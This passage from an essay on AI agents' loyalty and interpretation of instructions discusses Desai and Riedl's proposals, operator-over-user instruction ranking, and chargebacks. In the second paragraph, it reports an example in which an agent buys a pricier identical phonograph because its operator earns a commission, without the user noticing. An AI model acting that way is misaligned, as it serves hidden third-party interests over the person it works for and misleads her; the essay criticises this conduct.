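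Loyalty doesn't appear in the table because it comes from agency law rather than from courts' methods of reading, but an agent's lack of loyalty also affects how it interprets instructions. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks for a phonograph costing less than $450. One seller offers a model for $300, but the agent buys an identical one elsewhere for $350 because the company that runs the agent earns a commission on the more expensive one. The price is well within the user's limit, so she has no sign that anything is wrong. A loyal agent would have understood that "less than $450" set a maximum and that she would rather pay $300.

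Written guidance can make this problem worse. Desai and Riedl point out that under the Model Spec of February 2025, a model put the instructions of the business deploying it above the user's. In one approved example, a shop's assistant steers a customer away from a competitor's product. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version leaves this ranking fundamentally unchanged. There are good reasons for the ranking, such as stopping users from switching off a business's safety rules. But it also means the agent may interpret a customer's words using instructions she can't see, from a company that profits from one of the interpretations.

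Riedl and Desai propose that developers add loyalty and disclosure to the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Disclosure means telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent and whom it represents, so that a hotel, for example, could decline bookings from agents that keep cancelling. Neither addition would provide an independent party to decide whether an agent had misread its principal. The closest existing tool is the chargeback, because the card company can side with the buyer or the seller and has no stake in defending the agent's reading. But chargebacks cover only payments. If an owner says her agent misread "use" and the developer disagrees, she usually has no comparable independent party to turn to except a court.
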